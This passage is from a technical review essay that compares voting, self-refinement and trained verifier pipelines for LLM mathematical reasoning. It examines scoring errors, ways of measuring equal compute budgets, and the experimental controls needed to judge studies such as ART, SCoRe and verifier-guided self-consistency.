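A scoring error can also replace one method with another. Best-of-eight stores a list of eight solutions, and an early version of Mirzaei's analysis took a vote over any such list. It therefore discarded the model's choice and scored best-of-eight as if it were self-consistency. Mirzaei noticed only because the two methods had exactly the same accuracy in every setting. Self-Refine's five exact ties with a single attempt are worth investigating for the same reason. The rewrites may almost never have changed an answer, they may have fixed as many answers as they spoiled each time, or there may be another scoring error. Mirzaei released all the generations, so anyone can count the changed answers.

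Missing questions can also distort a comparison. In one run, 151 requests failed because eight long solutions did not fit into the prompt for the ninth call. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so the remaining questions were much easier than the full set. The 1.5B model scored 67.9% with a single greedy attempt on its 78 remaining MATH-500 problems, compared with 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei reran the failed requests with more room for the prompt.

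### A token limit that helped voting

One remaining source of unfairness was the 1,024-token output limit on each call, which cut off some MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. A single attempt scores zero if it is cut off, but a vote can still produce an answer as long as some of its samples finish. In the worst case, Reflexion on the 1.5B model, 16% of responses contained no readable answer.

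Mirzaei repeated the MATH-500 analysis on only those questions that every method had answered, between 84 and 109 of the 150 depending on the model. Several verdicts changed:

- Best-of-eight at 7B went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it, a significant gain.
- Plan-and-Solve at 3B went from 4.9 points above voting to 8.5 above it, also significant.
- Self-Refine at 7B went from a significant loss of 6.3 points to a loss of 4.5 that could be chance.
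- Best-of-eight at 1.5B still trailed by 6.9 points, but no longer significantly.

The finding that "nothing beat voting" therefore depends partly on how one treats unfinished answers. The smaller set is not clearly fairer, because it leaves out the longest and hardest problems. The GSM8K results, which include five of the ten reliable losses, are safer because every answer there was readable.

The study covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, with fixed settings for every method. Voting also suits mathematics better than it suits the open-ended writing that Self-Refine was largely designed for.

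### Refinement with thirteen times as many calls

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its method draws eight solutions, refines each one four times and then takes a vote. Each refinement uses three model calls, one to continue or rewrite the solution, one to criticise it and one to correct it. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% with an ordinary eight-sample vote. Three larger models gained between 2.6 and 6.6 points over voting.

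Voting and refinement both start with eight samples, but voting makes 8 calls while refinement makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104, or 13 times as many. Bilal and colleagues report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, and acknowledge that this measure "does not constitute a direct equal-budget comparison".

Their estimates of computation suggest that the gap can be even wider. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refinement used 748 trillion more arithmetic operations than one greedy attempt and 728 trillion more than voting, so voting used only about 19 trillion more than the single attempt. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one, refinement used about 34 times as much as voting. The same calculation gives about 6 times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

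A vote over 104 samples might not have caught up. On Mirzaei's MATH-500 curves, going from about eight samples to 16 added only 1 to 3 points. More votes might well have matched the 2.6 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained, but would be very unlikely to have matched the smallest model's 28.6.

That largest gain has other problems. Without the critique step, the pipeline still scored 55.6%, so about 26 of the 28.6 points did not depend on criticism. The model also started very low, at 26.2% for a greedy attempt. Mirzaei's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 47.3% on 150 of these problems, and 58.0% with a vote of eight, the same score that Bilal and colleagues reached with 104 calls. The two groups probably used different versions of the model or very different test set-ups. My best guess is that Bilal and colleagues' model often failed to finish or format its first answer,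 so it gained a lot from being told to continue and rewrite it.

Several of the other benchmarks are tiny. The two sets from AIME, a mathematics competition, have 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. AMC has 40, so one is worth 2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 10-point lead over voting on AIME 2025 is therefore a difference of three questions. A few AMC scores, such as 21.05%, are not possible with 40 questions, so some questions may be missing from those runs.

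The results of the two studies are compatible. Mirzaei's Self-Refine follows a single solution, so one bad rewrite ruins the answer, whereas Bilal and colleagues refine eight solutions and then take a vote among them. They found that correction sometimes did more harm than good to individual solutions, but the vote offset much of the harm. Refining before a vote may well be useful, but showing this would require a baseline that uses the whole budget for more samples.

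### What counts as the same cost

"The same budget" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning can determine the result. In a hypothetical example, a question is 100 tokens long, a solution 300 and a critique 100. Three rounds of self-refinement produce four solutions and three critiques, totaling 1,500 tokens. If every call rereads the question and everything written so far, the model also reads 5,200 tokens. To produce a single sample for a vote, the model reads 100 tokens and writes 300.

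| Cost measure | Three rounds of refinement | One sample | Equal-cost vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 sample |
| Tokens written | 1,500 | 300 | 5 samples |
| Calls | 7 | 1 | 7 samples |
| Money, if written tokens cost five times as much as read ones | 12,700 units | 1,600 units | 7 samples, nearly 8 |
| Tokens read and written | 6,700 | 400 | 16 samples |
| Waiting time | 1,500 tokens in a row | 300 tokens | As many samples as the hardware can run at once |

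The baselines for refinement get stronger further down the table. Bilal and colleagues used the one in the first row, which favors refinement the most.

**Tokens written**, Mirzaei's measure of budget, favors methods that reread a lot. For best-of-eight, Mirzaei could reconstruct the number of tokens read, because the ninth call's input includes all eight solutions. Including these tokens increased the 3B model's loss on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Debate and self-refinement would also look worse, but Mirzaei had not stored enough data to calculate by how much.

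The cost in **money** depends on the provider. *Reasoning in Token Economies* points out that a provider may charge only once for reading a prompt when a user requests many samples from it, which makes voting even cheaper.

**Computation**, usually measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), is roughly twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. This allows comparisons between models of different sizes, but the result depends on the software. If the server keeps earlier text in memory, it processes each token only once, so in the example both refinement and a vote of five process 1,600 tokens. The formula also favours revision, which needs longer contexts, because it leaves out the extra work of attending to them.

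**Waiting time** favours voting most, because samples can run in parallel while a rewrite has to wait for its critique. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, show that measuring time instead of tokens can reverse a result. They compared a longer chain of reasoning with a vote over shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The longer chain needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, but voting reached it up to 1.6 times faster.

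No single measure of budget suits everyone, because a company that pays per token is limited by money and a user waiting for a reply is limited by time. A study that records calls, tokens read, tokens written and time lets both compare the methods under their own budgets.

### Where revision wins

The best-known result in favour of revision comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They considered prompted self-correction largely ineffective for reasoning, so they trained a model to revise. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to repair mistakes rather than start again.

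With this model, a chain of N revisions narrowly beat N independent answers. A vote or a verifier still had to pick the final answer from the chain, because a revision turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. The best mix of revisions and independent answers depended on difficulty. Easy questions did best with revision alone, and hard ones often did best with several independent chains of revisions. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the answers, for example 64 instead of 256.

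Snell and colleagues measured compute by the number of answers generated. Each revision also takes up to four earlier answers as input, so a narrow lead for revision could disappear if all tokens were counted. Training the model to revise takes further compute, and it makes this a different kind of evidence from Mirzaei's. It shows that a model can learn to revise well enough to compete with sampling, but not whether a prompt alone can achieve that.

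Sharma and Chopra (2025) argue in *The Sequential Edge* that prompting a model to revise its work can beat a vote over independent solutions. They tested five open models with 20 billion parameters or more, comparing a vote over three, six or nine solutions with the same number of revision steps. Each step prompted the model to continue and check its earlier work, and they then combined the answers from all the steps. Revision won 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six revision steps and 30.0% with a vote over six solutions.

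That 30.0% is suspiciously low, since a vote of six by GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model in the study, scored 46.7% on the same questions. A likely cause is the limit of 4,096 tokens per step. An independent solution that hits the limit is lost, but a revision step can continue from where the last one stopped. The gains fit this explanation. They average about 32 points for the two Qwen models on AIME, which calls for long solutions, and about 2 points for the other three models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Counting the unfinished solutions would show whether the limit is the cause.

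It is also uncertain whether the budgets matched. Sharma and Chopra state that six steps and six samples each used exactly 24,576 tokens, but that is the maximum allowed. Their efficiency figures (58.7% accuracy at 13.8 points per thousand tokens) imply only about 4,300. Their best evidence is a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, in which they forced Qwen3-30B to use its full budget, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Revision led by 6.6 to 8.9 points across that range. This is a counterexample to the view that sampling always wins, although it covers only one model and one benchmark.

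Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite. They tested models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B, that write a long chain of thought before answering. When both methods generated the same number of solutions, independent sampling beat revision on AIME 2025 and a set of programming problems.

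They then looked for the reason. Taking a vote over the revised solutions did not close the gap. Long context did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left accuracy at about 62% to 63%. However, models that could see their earlier solutions did far less reasoning and often repeated themselves. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same reasoning, when the correct answer was 735.

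Because later solutions involve less thinking, eight revisions may use fewer written tokens than eight independent samples. Comparing equal numbers of solutions therefore favoured sampling here, whereas comparing equal numbers of starting samples favoured refinement in Bilal and colleagues' study.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counted generated tokens. For two reasoning models, QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, independent sampling raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer much more than repeated revision did. Revision stopped helping the DeepSeek model after about 10,000 tokens.

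There is still a good argument for revision on hard problems. If a model almost never finds the right answer, voting cannot help, and even a perfect verifier may need an enormous number of samples. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes from this that further progress requires more work on individual answers. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, trained for this kind of work, that runs 16 attempts at a programming problem in parallel, with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision in each. The system's single final answer was right as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts was, which is the most that any method of choosing among those 16 could achieve. However, it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, far more than 16 ordinary attempts would need, so the result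 is evidence that revision can reach this accuracy, but not that it does so efficiently.

### Larger models, and the limits of voting

Mirzaei's largest model has 7 billion parameters, so self-criticism may still help larger models. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that require knowing a complete set of facts, such as all the constellations. They did not match token budgets, but some of their settings use similar numbers of model calls. Three rounds of self-refinement (seven calls) lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 35.9% to 32.8%, while a vote over eight answers raised it to 38.1%. For all 11 models, voting improved scores, and the second and third rounds of refinement lowered them.

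Having the model pick from its own samples worked much better there than in Mirzaei's tests. For every model, even the smallest, it scored within a point of voting when given 16 samples. So the poor judging that Mirzaei saw in models below 7B may depend on the task or the prompt as well as on size.

For small models, voting itself can be a poor use of tokens. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among five answers with one greedy attempt for two models of about a billion parameters or less. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other. Even where it raised accuracy, it changed between 3% and 10.5% of all answers from right to wrong. Most of these wrong answers won with only one or two of the five votes.

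A fair baseline for a small model should therefore include a single greedy attempt as well as the voting curve. In Mirzaei's data, a greedy attempt by the 3B model scored 61.3% on MATH-500, while one sample at temperature 0.7 scored 55.7%. A method that uses little compute could beat the one-sample score at the start of the curve and still do worse than greedy decoding.

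## Trained verifiers and refiners: separating the method from what it was given

Unlike a prompted method, a trained pipeline gets help before the test begins, which a count of the tokens it uses per question leaves out. It may have been trained on a model's attempts at thousands of practice problems, each marked right or wrong using known answers. A stronger model may have written the training examples, or may judge answers during the test. The pipeline may also have extra parameters. Running a generator with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) and a 7B verifier takes far more computation than running the generator alone.

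Any of this help could explain why a pipeline beats its untrained base model. Most of the 2023 and 2024 base models here are out of date, but the experiments are still useful for their controls, extra runs that each remove or match one kind of help.

### ART: a small model decides when a large one revises

Shridhar and colleagues illustrate ART with a problem in which John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children, at $60 a pair. The base model, LLaMA 70B, counts 12 shoes in its draft and applies the $60 price to each one, for a total of $720.

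1. **Ask.** The Asker writes two questions (how many pairs did John buy, and how much did he pay?) and decides that the draft has not answered both.
2. **Refine.** The 70B model works through those questions and gets six pairs and $360.
3. **Trust.** The Truster, a 13B model, scores both solutions and keeps the one with the higher score.

To train the Asker, the researchers first fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on GSM8K's worked solutions. They then had the 70B model write five drafts for each training problem and labelled each draft by its final answer. Using these drafts, they trained the Asker to write the sub-questions supplied with the dataset before giving its verdict. Without the sub-questions, an Asker trained to give only a yes or no never triggered a revision. They trained the Truster on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

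| System, GSM8K | After refinement (%) | After choosing between draft and rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B, one draft | 59.7 | – |
| LLaMA 70B refines and judges itself | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| With 7B Asker and Truster | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| With 13B Asker and Truster | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| With 70B Asker and Truster | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA 70B fine-tuned on GSM8K, one attempt | 63.2 | – |

The paper claims that a trained 7B model can outperform a model ten times its size at self-refinement by up to 5 points. On GSM8K with this base model, the 7B Asker leads by 61.3% to 59.8%, a difference of about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. The 5-point lead on GSM8K came from a 70B Asker working with the chat version of LLaMA 70B.

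The 7B model didn't solve any of the problems itself. The 70B model wrote every draft and rewrite in both conditions, so the comparison is between the 70B model alone and the same model with help from the trained 7B model. The 7B model had learned from thousands of worked solutions and labelled drafts, while the 70B model had only a few examples in its prompt. The help also added 7B parameters, or 20B with the Truster.

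With LLaMA 70B as the base model, the 7B Asker's advantage also depended on learning from the 70B model's mistakes. When it learned from its own drafts instead of the 70B model's, the pipeline scored 59.2%, slightly below a single draft. With the 13B Asker, the same change lowered the score by only 0.4 points, and with ChatGPT as the base model it made almost no difference for either Asker.

The most important control, in the last row of the table, is fine-tuning the 70B model directly on the worked solutions. This gave 63.2%, about the same as the pipeline with the 13B Asker and better than with the 7B one. That figure comes from another paper, so the test set-up may differ. Still, there is little sign that the pipeline used the training data better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Shridhar and colleagues therefore recommend ART as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning a large model.

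ART raised the score of ChatGPT, which people outside OpenAI could not freely fine-tune, from 77.7% to 82.6%. Huang and colleagues got 82.5% without any training, by taking a vote among three answers.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, the refinement step also received correct facts from the dataset. The first draft was written without them, so any gain over the draft comes partly from those facts.

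### One refiner, several verifiers

ART changes several parts at once. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) keeps the refiner fixed and changes only the verifier that decides which answers to revise.

Their method, SCORE, trains a refiner without examples from a stronger model. It is unrelated to the later method SCoRe. The base model attempted each training question ten times, and the researchers paired its wrong solutions with right ones. The model then explained each error while seeing the right solution. The researchers kept the explanations that led the model to a correct rewrite and used them for training. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, they kept 14,499 of 56,843 explanations. The finished refiner writes a critique and a correction without seeing a right solution.

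The results for Gemma-7B show how much performance depends on the verifier. The refiner for the two mathematics columns was trained only on GSM8K, and the refiner for QASC, a multiple-choice reasoning test, was trained on CommonSenseQA.

| Who decides which answers to revise | GSM8K (%) | 181 easy MATH problems (%) | QASC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first answer) | 36.3 | 27.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-7B, trained as a verifier | 36.7 | 27.1 | 65.2 |
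| GPT-4, prompted | 42.5 | 39.2 | 72.8 |
| The answer key | 47.4 | 44.2 | 77.3 |

The model gained almost nothing with its own verifier, although the refiner was capable of much more. Training the refiner also mattered. Even when the answer key was used to choose the drafts, an untrained refiner reached only 37.7% on GSM8K.

However, Shridhar and colleagues list GPT-4's own score on GSM8K as 91.9%, more than twice what the pipeline achieved with its help. The GPT-4 row is good evidence that verification was the bottleneck, which the experiment was designed to test, but there would be little reason to use this pipeline instead of GPT-4 alone.

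Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls that many papers omit, and reported both in appendices. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on its own correct solutions, a technique called rejection sampling fine-tuning. This raised its single-attempt GSM8K score from 37.2% to 42.7%, compared with 41.4% for the trained refiner with GPT-4 as verifier.

The fine-tuned model also helps explain the refiner's best result. When the answer key was used to identify Llama's wrong answers, the refiner repaired 14.0% of them, a gain of 8.8 points. Giving all the questions Llama got wrong to the fine-tuned model for a fresh attempt would have gained at least 5.5 points, because the final score could not be lower than the fine-tuned model's own 42.7%. More than half of the refiner's gain could therefore come from solving the problem again with a better-trained model, without using the critique.

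Adding the refiner to the fine-tuned model gave 42.8% accuracy with the model's own small verifier and 46.3% with GPT-4 as verifier. With GPT-3.5 as verifier, accuracy fell to 31.5%, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher than the small verifier on F1, a common measure of how well a classifier finds errors. GPT-3.5 probably lowered accuracy by sending too many correct answers to the refiner. The small verifier had a confidence threshold tuned for final accuracy, so it could avoid harm by rarely intervening.

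The second control used the small verifier only to choose among answers. Llama solved each problem ten times, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to the verifier's score. Without using GPT-4, this method scored 44.3% on GSM8K, higher than refinement under GPT-4's supervision. Adding the refiner to the weighted vote raised the GSM8K score to 46.0% but lowered Llama's score on the MATH problems by 1.1 points, or two problems. Because the refiner added new solutions to the vote, a fair test would have added the same number of ordinary samples to the verifier-only vote.

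Selection took 4.5 times as long as a single answer. One refinement with the small verifier took only 1.3 times as long, but it gained only 0.3 points.

### SCoRe: learning to correct or learning to solve

Training one model both to solve and to revise removes the extra parameters. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trains Gemini 1.5 Flash this way on MATH problems, using only the model's own solutions and an answer checker. The paper's method, SCoRe, is also designed to prevent two failures found in simpler training.

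A model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes learns to correct those, but its own mistakes change as it trains. SCoRe therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new attempts and gets a reward for correct ones. The model can also learn to write the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the base model's. The second rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

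| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Rescues (% of problems) | Regressions (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| None, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| STaR: fine-tuning on its own successful revisions | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT: fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
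| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The 15.6% improvement in self-correction reported in the abstract is the difference between how much the base model's score changes from the first attempt to the second (−11.2 points) and how much SCoRe's does (+4.4). Most of it comes from the base model's drop on the second attempt, which a user could avoid by stopping after the first. SCoRe's final answer is 11.8 points better than the base model's first attempt.

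Little of that depends on correction. The control run, which used reinforcement learning on single attempts, scored 61.8% with one answer, so learning to revise added 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, and required a second answer. SCoRe finished 10.2 points ahead of Pair-SFT, but ordinary reinforcement learning was already 7.6 points ahead without any revision.

The rescue and regression columns show that the model mostly learned when to leave a correct answer alone. Compared with the base model, SCoRe cut regressions from 15.8% to 1.4% of problems but increased rescues only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

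The coding results are better evidence that training can teach correction. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. The first score was slightly below the untrained model's, so better first answers cannot explain the gain. But Kumar and colleagues ran the single-attempt control only on MATH, so it is unclear how well the same amount of ordinary training would have done on code.

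They also combined SCoRe with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions before voting gained 10.5. This compares two ways of using a model already trained to revise, but it leaves out a vote over 32 solutions from the model trained on single attempts, which started out stronger.

### Newer verifiers, and what a token count leaves out

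In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to the same problem, explain their faults and rate each from 0 to 10. The mathematics data for this "Explanatory Verifier" consisted of 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions, with each solution labelled by whether its answer was right. At test time, the verifier rates two solutions. If it rejects both, the generator writes one more at a time until the verifier accepts one or a limit is reached.

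Unlike a vote, this process can catch cases where two solutions agree on the same wrong answer. Garg and colleagues compared it with voting and with using untrained Qwen3-8B as the verifier. The trained verifier beat the untrained one at every limit. It beat voting at low limits and roughly matched it at high ones, with up to three times fewer tokens. The main text does not specify whether that count includes the verifier's own reasoning.

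The verifier also worked with a larger generator, Qwen3-32B, reaching 77% accuracy on AIME 2025 with three-quarters of the tokens that voting used. When it solved the problems itself, the verifier scored 78% on AIME 2024 and 68% on AIME 2025, compared with 77% and 66% for the untrained model, so training had not simply made it much better at solving the problems.

In a second experiment, another model wrote a final answer using two solutions from Qwen3-8B and the verifier's comments on them. GPT-OSS-20B gained the most, going from 65% to 71% on AIME 2025, or about two of 30 questions. The main text doesn't include a score for GPT-OSS-20B solving the problems from scratch, so we can't tell whether it needed the two solutions or the comments.

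A verifier can also step in before a solution is finished. In Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, the generator proposes one reasoning step at a time. One trained model estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and another estimates the probability Q that a solution continuing from there will succeed. The program accepts the step with probability

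$$w = (V \cdot Q)^{\alpha}$$

where a larger α makes it stricter. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the chance of acceptance is 72% at α = 1 but only 19% at α = 5. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five at random, strongly favouring those with higher scores. It builds five complete solutions in this way and takes a vote.

The main experiment used a 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math generator and 7B verifiers. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Computation per question is in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

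| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9 | 587 | 2.1 |
| Vote of 25 | 56.2 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by verifier scores | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Best verifier-guided search baseline, with a vote | 60.7 | 12,639 | 216.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 1 | 59.5 | 10,138 | 194.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290.2 |

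With about the same number of generated tokens, the best version beats a plain vote by 6.9 points. But it uses 6.5 times as much computation, because the 7B verifiers process a great deal of text. They generate almost none, so counting only generated tokens misses most of their computation.

The weighted vote helps to separate the gain from having a verifier from the gain from using it during generation. Adding a verifier to 25 ordinary solutions added 3.2 points, and using verifiers during generation added another 3.7 with only 15% more computation. The 3.7 points are the better estimate of what the new method contributes. Fadeeva and colleagues tried four values of α and reported test results for all of them, so the best result may slightly overstate the gain. At α = 1, the method only matched the weighted vote, though with less computation.

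The verifiers' training data came from MATH, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The best version beat a plain vote of 25 by 4.6 points on MATH and by 6.3 to 8.5 points on the other four benchmarks.

A more serious gap is that all the generators had 4B parameters or fewer, while the main verifiers had 7B. With 290 TFLOPs, a 7B model from the same family could write about 30 solutions of the same length. A vote over those 30 would show whether a 7B model is more useful for judging a small model's solutions or for writing its own.

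### When to overrule a vote

Ma and Zhang ran that kind of comparison for models that help one another without additional training. In Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, the starting point is a vote over 16 responses, and a second procedure may replace the winner with another answer. If there are R rescues and D regressions among N cases, the change in accuracy is

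$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}$$

Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect. With O the number of overrides, the same change can be written as

$$\Delta A = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O}-\frac{D}{O}\right)$$

which separates how often a method intervenes from how well its interventions turn out. A method can score a gain of 2 points by making two rescues per 100 questions and no regressions, or by making twelve rescues and ten regressions. The second method is much riskier to use on new questions, where the balance might shift slightly.

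Ma and Zhang used 150 questions from five recent mathematics contests and three open reasoning models: an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. On average, voting among 16 responses gave the right answer 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. The vote was therefore wrong on 21.6% of questions, and a right answer was available in 43% of those cases (9.3 points; 95% interval 32% to 56%). A verifier that can only choose among the existing answers could not repair the other 57%.

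Picking the right answer is hard even when it is among the candidates. In a separate experiment, the much larger gpt-oss-120b chose from R1-8B's five most common answers. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions.

The main comparison therefore used procedures that can produce new answers. Each procedure made eight further attempts, and the program replaced the answer chosen by vote only if enough of those attempts agreed on a different one. The minimum was five, six, seven or all eight.

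**More reasoning by the same model** rarely changed anything. It gained 0.7 points when five of the eight new responses had to agree and nothing when seven did. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually failed to agree on any answer, and in 31% of these cases at least five repeated the mistake.

**Programs** did better. The model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and a computer ran them. When five had to agree, programs overruled the vote in 5.0 of every 100 cases, with 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions, a gain of about 2.1 points. Requiring six to agree removed all the observed regressions and left 2.59 rescues. The stricter setting is clearly safer, though the two are almost equal in accuracy. When all eight had to agree, programs changed the answer on only eight distinct questions, so the lack of regressions there is weak evidence of safety.

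In a smaller test, gpt-oss-20b had to predict the output of its programs instead of having a computer run them. Running the programs gained 3.3 points, while predicting their output produced no overrides. This is a good control because the programs were identical, although the overrides from running them involved only five questions.

Help from another model produced the largest gains over the base model. The table shows the results when five of the helper's eight responses had to agree.

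| Base and more accurate helper | Base alone, 16 votes (%) | Combination (%) | Helper alone, the same 8 votes (%) | Helper alone, 16 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| R1-8B, Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

A vote over eight Qwen3-30B responses scored 84.0%, slightly more than combining the same eight with 16 responses from R1-8B. The combination raised R1-8B's accuracy by 14 points, but R1-8B's own vote contributed nothing measurable. Requiring more of the Qwen3-30B responses to agree made the combination worse, because more of R1-8B's mistakes then went uncorrected. When all eight had to agree, the combination scored about 14 points less than those eight responses did alone.

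Combining gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B may have helped. The combination scored 2.0 points more than Qwen3-30B's eight votes, but the interval runs from −0.4 to +4.7. In the other direction, letting gpt-oss-20b overrule Qwen3-30B gained at most 0.9 points. Ma and Zhang found no reliable benefit from combining two strong models on these 150 questions, though they could have missed a small one with so few questions. They recommend trying the more accurate model alone before adding an override method to a weaker one.

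### Controls for a trained pipeline

These experiments suggest five controls. None of the studies in the table ran all five, although some controls don't apply to every design.

| Method | Base trained on the same data | Verifier only selects | Verifier or generator swapped | Stronger component alone | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Partly, with a score from another paper | No | Yes | Yes | Partly counted |
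| SCORE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not counted |
| SCoRe | Yes | No separate verifier | Yes, for code repair | Only one model | Similar training budgets |
| Explanatory Verifier | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not counted |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mentioned, not counted |
| Cross-model overrides | No training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No training |

**Training the base model on the same data** as a control accounted for all of ART's advantage over self-refinement with the 7B Asker, and for most of SCoRe's gain. But a pipeline can still show a gain under this control. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the generator was first trained on the training set until it stopped improving, and adding a trained verifier still brought a significant gain over letting the generator check itself.

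The control is especially important when one model both solves and checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it only to solve them. A pipeline built on such a model could improve because its first answers are better, even if checking never changes an answer. Reporting results for the first attempt after training, as Kumar and colleagues did, shows whether first answers improved.

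**One baseline should use the same verifier only to select.** If a weighted vote or best-of-N with that verifier does as well as the full pipeline, the refiner is unnecessary. Both methods should produce the same number of solutions, counting rewrites, since each rewrite gives the verifier another answer to choose from. A trained verifier can make selection a strong baseline, unlike the untrained judges in Mirzaei's tests, which mostly did worse than picking the most common answer.

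A verifier or refiner may have learned the habits of one generator, so a fair comparison tests it with more than one. Kumar and colleagues had models trained with Pair-SFT and SCoRe repair faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2. The Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of them and the SCoRe model 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, Pair-SFT lost 1.8 points and SCoRe gained 12.2, a difference that the test on PaLM 2's programs did not show.

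**The stronger component should be tested alone, even if it contributes only a hint.** In *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a template for each type of task, listing its variables, constraints and solution strategy, and other models used these templates to guide their revisions. Average accuracy over five tasks rose from 11% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28% to 62% for Llama-3.3-70B.

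GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 30% on its first attempt and 54% after revising with its own templates. It therefore did better alone than with Qwen. Llama with the template beat GPT-4o-mini alone, which supports combining the two. But Rahmani and colleagues chose each template from cases where GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its answer, and identifying those cases requires the answer key. If the cases came from the test questions, as seems likely, some of the gain came from the key. Choosing templates on separate practice questions would show whether the gain depends on having the test answers.

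A fair comparison should count training compute, including the compute used to make the training data. Shridhar and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning LLaMA 70B took 1.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and training a 13B model took 3 × 10¹⁷. The version of ART that matched fine-tuning uses two trained 13B models, so training them would take 40% as many operations. But the 70B model also had to write about 37,000 drafts to train the Asker. At 150 tokens each, the drafts add roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, bringing the total to 93% of the fine-tuning figure.

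ART still needs far less training time, with 4 GPU hours for the 13B Truster compared with 75 for fine-tuning. But once trained, the fine-tuned model answers each question in one call, while ART has to check every draft and, with the 13B Asker, rewrite 36% of them.

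## Comparisons on essays and code, where answers cannot simply be counted

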